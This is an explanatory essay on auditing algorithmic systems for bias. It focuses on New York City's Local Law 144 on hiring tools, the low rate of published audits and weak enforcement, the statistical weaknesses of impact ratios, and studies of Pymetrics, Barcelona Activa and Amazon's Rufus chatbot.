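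*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) proposes a chatbot test intended for anyone to run. The auditor collects questions that real users might ask, rewrites them in several dialects, submits them all and compares the quality of the answers. The researchers tried this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 questions in six varieties of English.

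Rufus gave more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard American English. Much of the trouble came from questions without the word "is", which gives Amazon a specific fault to fix. When the researchers asked "Is this jacket machine washable?" and similar questions, Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong. When they left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, it got 25 of 36 wrong, or 69%, and searched for other products instead of answering.

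The researchers used a program to rewrite the questions, so they had evidence of bias against certain kinds of text and were careful not to claim more about the people who write that way. They would rather have recruited speakers of each dialect, but that costs money. They also acknowledge that their way of holding Amazon accountable is limited, because Amazon doesn't have to reply.

The most recent proposal asks auditors to look at who has power over a system. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a risk they call "bias laundering", in which an institution makes a political choice, turns it into a technical target, and then gets an audit to approve the result. Nobody has to intend this. Their power test consists of four questions:

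- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract, and can the customer switch to another provider?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the errors and the extra work?
- Who can contest a decision, and can they get it corrected in time?

An auditor who put the first question to the hospitals would have asked why they were predicting cost. The same question would have changed an audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants with psychological games. As Geiger and colleagues recount, the auditors found that the software complied with the four-fifths rule, but they declined to comment on whether such games were a rational or ethical way to choose employees, which an applicant might well consider the main issue.

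Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, some of which already include similar ones, rather than create a new agency. This makes the test easy to adopt, but the institutions answering the questions may have little interest in changing their plans.

### Can anyone fail a sociotechnical audit?

An impact ratio of 0.7 is clearly below a threshold of 0.8, but broader criteria are harder to apply. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, complained in 2023 that sociotechnical audits tend to have vague benchmarks, citing the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to undergo audits covering "systemic risks". The phrase is so broad that a company and its auditor can concentrate on the least threatening risks.

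The weakness of the power test is that Ragnedda and Ruiu say what an auditor should find out, but not which answers should stop a system from going ahead. A hospital could explain exactly who decided to predict cost, who owns the software and how to appeal, and then keep using it unchanged.

But vagueness is avoidable. Radiya-Dixit and Neff made their criteria specific enough that three police deployments failed them. Harvey and colleagues measured a broad concern about dialect by counting wrong answers. Shelby and colleagues expect people to use their taxonomy at different levels of detail. For example, a policy-maker could refer to quality-of-service harm in general, and an engineer could write a specific test for it.

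Metcalf and colleagues' argument helps explain a drawback of more precise standards. Once "consult the community" becomes "hold a public meeting", a police force can pass by holding a meeting and ignoring everyone who speaks. Geiger and colleagues would accept less precision in return for continuing public argument about the standards, and they don't mind if that slows companies down, but a regulator with hundreds of systems to check probably would. Its best available compromise may be specific criteria that it revises often, though each revision gives companies another chance to lobby.

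### Should governments ban some systems instead?

AI Now mainly objects to the whole strategy of relying on audits and assessments. It argues that companies can treat them as a routine business expense, because they require a process and rarely forbid anything. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have released their own auditing tools. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive rules premature and praised NIST's voluntary framework. AI Now would put more effort into firm prohibitions and into rules that limit the power of large technology companies.

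Another objection concerns who does the work. If a law gives researchers access to data and leaves them to find the harm, the company passes its safety checks to people with far less money. ShotSpotter, which sells police a system of microphones for detecting gunfire, once offered the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) a confidential look at its source code, but none of its data. According to Geiger and colleagues, the ACLU declined partly because it lacked the resources and partly because the code alone would not have settled anything. Inviting affected communities to take part can make the burden worse, since they may end up doing unpaid work to improve a system they never wanted.

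AI Now considers some audits useful. It says independent audits, including *Gender Shades*, have been pivotal in campaigns against harmful systems, and it approves of inspections in which regulators test whether a company has broken a clear rule.

Defenders of audits build on this concession, arguing that governments need reasons to ban something and that audits supply them. *Gender Shades* measured only how well software classified faces, but Geiger and colleagues think it lent credibility to later calls for public agencies to stop using such technology. Radiya-Dixit and Neff's work supported calls for a ban on police facial recognition in public places. In Chicago, researchers at the MacArthur Justice Center reviewed 21 months of police records and found that 86% of responses to ShotSpotter alerts ended with no report of a crime. The company replied that a shooting could have happened without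 leaving a record. Chicago stopped using the system in 2024, but its mayor had campaigned on ending the contract, so the audit was at most one influence among several.

Some bans don't depend on measurement. A legislature can ban employers from using software to read their workers' emotions, however accurate the software is, and the European Union has largely done so. AI Now quotes a critique of algorithmic fairness research by Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who worry that audits crowd out the question of whether a system would be just even if it "executes its task perfectly".

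The kind of evidence also matters. Microsoft fixed most of its software's errors on darker-skinned women within about a year, which greatly weakened any objection based only on those errors. Some campaigners against police surveillance never wanted the errors fixed, because more accurate software would make it easier to watch the minority neighbourhoods where police already use it most. Radiya-Dixit and Neff's findings are harder to answer with a software update, because better technology doesn't fix a failure to consult people.

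## Are audits rare because nobody is made to do them?

Few companies volunteer for audits, and Microsoft never asked for the one that exposed its software's errors on darker-skinned women. The simplest explanation is that no law makes them. If that fully explained why audits are rare, they would become common once a law required them. New York City began enforcing such a law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, and it applies to software that employers use in hiring and promotion.

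That autumn, students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and found 18. So a mandate isn't enough, at least in this form. But the missing audits could have several explanations, and an outsider usually can't tell which applies to a particular employer.

### What the law requires

An employer or employment agency in the city may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

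*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes the minimum an audit must contain. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor also calculates how often members of each group score above the median. The rules don't specify whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. They also leave out age and disability, so a fully compliant audit could contain nothing about two of the three kinds of discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday.

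The notice to candidates must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), an employer must offer an alternative to the tool only if some other law requires one, for instance because the candidate has a disability. Anyone else who objects to the tool can decline to apply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates what candidates get when it describes a right to "opt out" of the tool.

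An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The legislators didn't say whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant, so the real maximum could be much higher.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. It lets an employer keep using a tool that selects women at a third of the rate of men, provided the employer publishes the figure. There is no central register, so anyone comparing employers has to search their websites one at a time. Vendors have no duties under the law, mainly because the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. The employer must therefore arrange an audit of a product that it usually rents and whose inner workings it may never have seen.

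The city relied on publicity for the rest. It expected applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers to press vendors for better ones. That works only if applicants can find the audits.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. Since hardly any employer lets software make the whole decision, nearly everything depends on the words "substantially assist". Under the DCWP's rules, a tool that produces a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, meets this test if the employer does one of three things:

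- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including a person's judgement

Suppose two companies rent the same screening software. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40%, a recruiter's reading of the CV 30%, and a written test 30%. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other criterion. The second company gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, so it doesn't need one. An applicant who sends the same CV to both may get the same score, but only the first company has to publish anything about the software.

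Each company also judges for itself how much its process relies on the score. If recruiters at the second company are busy and read only the CVs with high scores, they are probably relying on the score alone at that stage, whatever the official weights are. Somebody inside the company might notice this, but the applicant wouldn't, and the law gives her no formal way to challenge the company's judgment.

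The definition is also narrow in a technical sense. It excludes a scoring sheet whose weights an employee sets by hand, even if the employee chose those weights to discriminate.

Industry and civil society groups disagreed over this wording. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 comments the city received in the last round of rule-making. Vendors and hiring platforms generally complained that the law was too broad, and one platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, predicting that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry asked the city to keep the test, and it did. Some of the researchers weren't neutral, since they had submitted comments on the civil society side. But auditors, who make money from the law and so had reason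 to defend it, made much the same criticism in interviews, and one said the definition "creates huge loopholes".

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell students to look for audits and notices as a determined job seeker would. The researchers started with a list of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added some large internship providers and the employers they already knew had published audits, and drew a random sample of 391. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending no more than 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students found.

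| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students found the search frustrating. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success, and many of the documents they took for audits were something else, such as diversity reports.

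About 95% of the 391 employers published no audit, but the share that broke the law is unknown because only the employers know whether the law covers them. Suppose all 18 published audits came from employers the law covers. If it covers 20 employers, 90% of them published an audit. If it covers 200, only 9% did.

The researchers call this null compliance, meaning that the public can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool. It might use one but have never heard of the law, have concluded that the tool is exempt, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have paid for an audit and decided to hide it. It might also have complied in a way the students couldn't see, by posting the audit where it was hard to find on its website or by sending the notice only to applicants, since the students didn't apply.

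The law may not have required all 18 of the published audits. One employer posted its audit beneath a long disclaimer arguing that its software wasn't the kind of tool the law covers.

The researchers also had Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, write to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them and two supplied audits. The other said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. The law changed that employer's practice without leading it to publish an audit.

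The sample leans towards the professional jobs that Cornell graduates tend to take, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. By early November 2024, the number of audits known to be public had risen to 116, which is still very few for a city with many thousands of employers.

### Why an employer might hide its audit

An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.7 complies with Local Law 144, but it also gives rejected applicants' lawyers a number below the four-fifths threshold. An independent expert has calculated that number with the same formula a discrimination investigator would use. No federal agency has promised leniency to employers who publish. Wright and colleagues argue that a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to risk the city's fine rather than publish.

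Even a large fine may not stop an employer from hiding a bad audit if it is unlikely to be caught. The city's theoretical maximum for a single year is $547,500, more than the $365,000 a tutoring company paid in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants. (A Local Law 144 audit wouldn't have revealed that fault, since it doesn't cover age.) Suppose, using invented figures, that an employer that hides a bad audit has a 1% chance each year of being caught and paying the full fine. Its expected fine is $5,475. If publishing the audit would add a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing $3 million, the expected cost of publishing is $30,000, so it is cheaper to break the law. If the chance of being caught rose to 10%, the expected fine would be $54,750 and publishing would be cheaper.

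There is some evidence that employers hide audits. Several audit providers interviewed for Groves and colleagues' study said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Nearly all the ratios that remained public were above 0.8, as one would expect if employers were withholding the low ones. But nobody has counted the withheld audits, and the auditors who mentioned them were describing only their own clients.

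The federal government's retreat from disparate impact cases has probably lowered the legal risk since these studies, but private lawsuits like Mobley's continue.

Vendors, by contrast, have an incentive to publish good results, which they can show to customers, and they can legally keep bad ones private. Five of the 19 audits that researchers found in the law's first month came from vendors, even though the law didn't require them to publish anything. Some companies that were required to publish apparently didn't.

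### What the auditors ran into

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked in or around the new audit business. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but didn't think it worked well. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

The first obstacle was often the client, who wanted to know whether an audit was a good use of money. The next was the vendor, which often has the data an employer needs for an audit and may regard it as a trade secret. One auditor called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to complying with the law and said they had to be fairly aggressive to get the data. Other auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements between the employer and the vendor.

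Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity because they considered the information too sensitive, and wrongly concluded that their hiring couldn't be biased. One client with no gender data assumed that half its applicants were women because women are about half the population.

These problems can delay an audit or make it worse, and they could stop a small employer from getting one at all. But they explain the missing audits less well than the scope rule or the fear of lawsuits, because the auditors were describing clients who had already decided to get an audit. An employer that had declared itself exempt would have had no reason to contact an auditor.

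The law did have some useful effects that don't show up in a count of published audits. One auditor said that preparing for an audit had given clients' staff a single document about their system and the sense that they were allowed a say in how the company used AI. Several auditors earned more from this kind of advice than from the audits. The advice may do some good inside companies, but it produces nothing that applicants can read.

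### One problem or seventeen?

If employers can decide for themselves that they are exempt, somebody needs to check those decisions. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, concluded that the DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective".

The department mostly waited for complaints, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites the public to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But applicants can hardly report a tool they weren't told about, so the employers most worth reporting, those that post neither an audit nor a notice, are the least likely to attract complaints.

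People who did want to complain had trouble getting through. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as members of the public with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, and that the department received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

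The most widely repeated finding concerns 32 companies whose published audits the department had reviewed. The department found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The comparison reflects badly on the department, but the 17 are potential violations. Nobody has established that all of them broke the law, and one company could account for several. They involve the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results.

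The department had picked these companies from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The finding therefore shows that the department missed faults in published audits, but not how many employers should have published one and didn't, which would be much harder to detect. DLA Piper adds that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so part of the difference may come from effort more than expertise.

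In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may well be true, but a law like this one would produce little public evidence even if most employers were breaking it. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for complaints, better training and technical help with reviewing audits. It partly accepted one more. It would not research why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, and it did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

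Wright and colleagues say the law does not let the department look for violations on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt say that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The department's reply supports the second reading, because it attributed its reliance on complaints to a shortage of resources, not a lack of authority.

### The department in 2026

That shortage has since eased. Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division.

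New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has mostly focused its enforcement on matters other than bias audits. The administration's first orders dealt with hidden fees and with subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). When DCWP publicised its work for job seekers in February, the cases were against employment agencies that had charged people illegal fees. None of the department's best-known cases this year appears to involve a missing bias audit, though it may have opened unannounced investigations.

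There are signs that this could change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a speech this autumn in which Levine set out a strategy for AI that relies heavily on enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale counts algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. So far, though, employers that have disclosed nothing since 2023 have had little reason to start.

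### What happens without a mandate

By comparison, New York's state agencies use AI under a January 2024 state policy that gives them little concrete instruction. The Comptroller examined how several agencies were following it, and BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that none of them had regularly audited its AI for accuracy, bias or reliability. Only the motor vehicles department had its own rules for overseeing AI, and it had exempted its facial recognition system from them. The state's office for the aging wasn't sure whether the policy covered a companion device it provides to older people.

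BABL AI sells audits, so it has an interest in reporting that there are too few. State agencies also differ from private employers in that they have no competitors to gain an advantage over with a good result. Still, the comparison suggests that audits are rare partly because nobody is required to do them. Regular audits did not appear at all under a general policy with no specific duty, while at least some employers commissioned and published audits of their screening tools under Local Law 144. Bandy's earlier review included no audits of that kind.

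A mandate therefore seems to raise the number of audits from almost none to a few. The scope rule is the best-supported explanation for why it didn't produce more, because 23 of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letter gave it, in effect, as their reason. Some of them were surely right that they were exempt. Fear of lawsuits explains some of the remaining gap, but the evidence for it is a handful of auditors' accounts. Weak enforcement probably didn't cause many missing audits by itself, but it made the other two reasons safer to act on, since employers with a doubtful claim to be exempt or a bad audit to hide could expect nobody to ask.

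Public information isn't enough to tell how many audits are missing for each of these reasons, but the department could find out. It could choose 50 large employers with no audit on their websites, ask each which hiring software it uses and how much weight recruiters give the scores, and compare the answers with the vendors' records. The city would need a broader law if most of the 50 turned out to be exempt, and would need to start issuing fines if most were not.

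## Does a passed audit show that people are treated fairly?

Even if every employer in New York City published its missing audit, job applicants would still have to work out what the figures meant. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so somebody who says that a hiring tool passed its audit may mean that its impact ratios were all at least 0.8, or just that the auditor used the word "passed". Either way, applicants learn less than they might think about how the tool treats people.

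### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 116 audits the researchers could find from the law's first 16 months. Gerchick works for the ACLU, which has firm views on hiring software, but the researchers published their data and code so that others could check their work.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had earlier looked at a smaller set and found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. An audit covers many groups, so it can easily contain 20 ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96²⁰). Low ratios probably cluster in certain audits, so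 the close match with 53% is partly luck.

The 53% figure doesn't prove widespread discrimination, because a ratio for a small group can fall below 0.8 by chance. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. None came from comparing men with women, which usually involves large groups.

A high ratio can mean just as little. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few records. In at least one case, the auditors generated applicants' scores at random. If every group's scores come from the same random draw, the groups will score about equally, however the tool treats real people. Another test dataset produced identical selection rates for every group.

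Even real records may come from other employers' applicants, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical figures in the audits of HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, the bank Citizens and the retailer Burlington. They think the figures probably came from the same analyses, though they couldn't confirm it. Someone applying to JetBlue might therefore be reading figures that mostly describe Pfizer's applicants, and she would have no way to tell.

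The records can also be old or come from another part of the country. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing company Eticas, suspect from the racial breakdowns in some audits that the applicants weren't from New York. They would allow only records from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. That rule would have complicated an audit at the accounting firm PwC (2026). The auditor used the firm's historic data and finished testing the tool this May, before the firm had begun to use it. Testing the tool first was sensible, but the results can't show how PwC's recruiters will use it.

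For tools that score applicants, the required comparison at the median can mislead because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't give their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, auditors left out far more people than they counted.

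The researchers worked out how much difference the missing people could make. For each group they calculated two extreme selection rates:

lowest rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

Both formulas assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The first also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the second assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each rate by the most-selected group's rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

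Suppose a tool selected 36 of the 80 applicants known to be Black, another 20 applicants didn't give their race, and the most-selected group had a selection rate of 0.5. The auditor would report a selection rate of 0.45 for Black applicants and an impact ratio of 0.9. But the true rate could be as low as 36 ÷ 100, if all 20 were Black and rejected, which gives a ratio of 0.72. It could be as high as 56 ÷ 100, if all 20 were Black and selected, which gives 1.12. So the true ratio might be well below the four-fifths threshold, or Black applicants might be the most-selected group.

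Among the audits that disclosed enough to do this calculation, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. The assumption behind this figure is extreme, because the unknown applicants can't all be Black and also all be Asian, and a tool is unlikely to have rejected every one of them. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, if Black people were 10% of the known applicants, two of the 20 unknown applicants would be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.88 and 0.93.

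Gerchick and colleagues doubt that the milder assumption is realistic, based on research into how employers collect this data. Under that assumption, some of the reported ratios also fell outside their own ranges because the selection rates in the audits didn't match the applicant numbers in the same tables. Rounding could explain only some of these mismatches.

The 70% and 28% figures therefore show how often the published data can't rule out a low ratio, not how often the true ratio was low. An employer could narrow the range considerably because it knows how many of the unknown applicants it selected. If it selected 10 of the 20 in the example, the ratio must be between 0.8 and 1.02, assuming the top group's rate stays at 0.5. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report how many applicants are unknown but not how many of them were selected.

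Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish this exemption because it removes groups that are often especially vulnerable to bias. However, a ratio for a group of five people would be nearly meaningless, because one decision would change the group's selection rate by 20 percentage points. Auditors could instead combine several years of data for such groups.

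### Averages that hide a bad job

Pooling causes problems even when the data is complete and recent. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Sarah Bana of Chapman University, who asks readers to imagine a tool that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours the same group for finance jobs. The table illustrates this with numbers.

| Jobs | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
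|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71, for group B |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6, for group A |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 |

An auditor who pools the two jobs finds equal selection rates for both groups, even though the tool fails the four-fifths rule against group A in finance and against group B in warehouse work. The higher selection rate for group A's warehouse applicants does not help the people in group A who applied for finance jobs.

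Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. A tool might select 70% of all warehouse applicants and 30% of all finance applicants, whatever their group. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for finance jobs and the other 20 for warehouse jobs, and group B does the reverse, the tool selects 38 people from group A and 62 from group B. The pooled ratio is 0.61, although the tool treats the groups identically in each job.

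### The same vendor, tested twice

Two studies of Pymetrics, which screens job applicants with psychological games, show how much the result depends on what the researchers test. The games are supposed to measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, Pymetrics has at least 50 of the client's employees play the games, then trains a model to recommend applicants who play like them.

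In 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined Pymetrics' safeguards, as they report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Pymetrics said it tested every model before release on a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000 people, with equal proportions from each racial group. The company would change or abandon any model that failed the four-fifths rule. The researchers read the source code and confirmed that the test worked as described. They also confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as an input.

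The researchers then tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data on a client's employees, and couldn't. But they found that the software didn't prevent a Pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. To guard against this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers considered reasonable protection.

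Pymetrics paid for the audit and agreed on its scope with the researchers in advance. They left out the value of the games themselves, the company's annual tests on real applicants, and combinations of race and sex.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied what happened to real applicants. Pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, Pymetrics's models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers think employers were unlikely to consider those further.

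Across all positions combined, Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.9, and every racial group's ratio was above 0.8. The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance after adjusting for the number of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
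|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Group members who applied to at least one such position | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Group's applications that went to such positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The share of Black applicants affected is much larger than the share of positions with adverse impact because some of those positions attracted many applications. The researchers also compared groups by race and sex together and found that just over half of Black women had applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women.

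The two studies are consistent with each other. Wilson and colleagues checked that Pymetrics properly tested its models on a reference group before release. But the people who apply for a particular job may differ from that group, so a model can pass the test and then recommend too few of the Black people who apply. The company's annual tests on real applicants were the check most likely to reveal this, but Wilson and colleagues did not audit them.

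The newer study has weaknesses too. It covers one vendor, whose games are very different from software that reads CVs, and its data ends in 2022. About 60% of applicants didn't give their race, so Bommasani and colleagues couldn't count them and had to skip positions with too little data. They expect that they missed some adverse impact as a result. They are probably right about the total, but as in the New York audits, any individual ratio might be higher or lower if everyone had answered. The researchers also don't know whether another model could have served the employers equally well with less adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants, which can matter in deciding whether an employer broke the law.

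### Turned down everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues could also follow the same person from one employer to the next, which an auditor working for a single employer can't do. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. That is a small number of people, since only 522 applicants in the data applied to exactly ten, but the researchers found more repeated rejection than chance would predict at every number of applications.

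Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against her for that long. Some employers also shared a model, though few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers.

The researchers compared their results with an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that relying on one vendor causes the excess.

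Kline and his colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants vary in quality, which weakens the comparison. Ten careful recruiters working independently might all reject the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues admit that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell how much of the repeated rejection comes from the shared vendor.

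The researchers had Pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 recommended each person. But people don't apply for hundreds of jobs. When the researchers restricted each person to positions related to the ones they had chosen, applicants needed about 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation. If the models' decisions had been independent of one another, ten would have been enough.

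### Equal hiring and unequal shortlists in Barcelona

A third kind of average combines all the stages of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an analyst at the agency turns it into search terms, searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draws up a shortlist. The employer makes the final choice. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

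Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But analysts shortlisted women less often for the better jobs.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
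| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The candidates didn't choose which vacancies the agency considered them for, so women's own preferences about those vacancies can't easily explain the gaps. Differences in qualifications or experience might, but the data included neither. It also lacked the sex of 24% of candidates.

Galdón-Clavell also could not tell whether the software or the analysts caused the gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency keeps no record of which filters they used. If analysts were using those filters, an audit of the software alone might have found nothing wrong.

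Galdón-Clavell, who founded Eticas, which sells audits of this broader kind, argues that a New York-style audit would have declared the system fair. That is slightly overstated, because a New York auditor would measure who moved forward in the process, which is closer to shortlisting than to hiring. But the auditor could legally combine part-time and full-time jobs, which would make the gap look smaller. The hiring figures are also uncertain, because the agency doesn't systematically track what employers do with its shortlists.

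The evidence for two other findings is weaker. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates and 11.9% of men, and the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. However, there were only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but don't appear in the records, so auditors can't calculate an impact ratio for them. They may never have registered, or somebody may have removed them from the dataset.

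The results also depended on the year. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell by half. An audit of only the 2022 data would have been accurate for that year but would have missed the much larger gap in 2017.

### What better rules could and couldn't fix

Missing data is probably the easiest of these failures to reduce. A city could require auditors to publish a range for each ratio, along with the selection rate of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. It couldn't make applicants disclose their race or sex, and some people have good reasons not to tell an employer their race.

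Rules could also stop pooling from hiding bad results. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately, as American employment guidelines already expect. But many positions attract too few applicants for a reliable ratio. Even with millions of applications, the researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. A small employer that hires three people a year would learn almost nothing from its own figures. Auditors could publish the pooled ratio alongside a separate ratio for each position with enough applicants, and state how many positions were too small to test.

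Measuring at the wrong stage can also be fixed, but it would take more work. Employers would have to record who reached each stage, from the first search to the job offer, and auditors would have to calculate a ratio for each one. In Barcelona, the analysts would need to start saving their search terms and filters. No single employer's records can reveal repeated rejection, so a regulator would have to get the data from vendors, as Bommasani and colleagues did with the cooperation of Pymetrics.

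No version of the impact ratio can show that a tool judges people sensibly. An employer with enough applicants could toss a coin for each one and get a ratio close to 1 for every group, but every applicant would have reason to complain about how they were treated. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness would also have passed a comparison of selection rates, and a set of games unrelated to the job might pass too.

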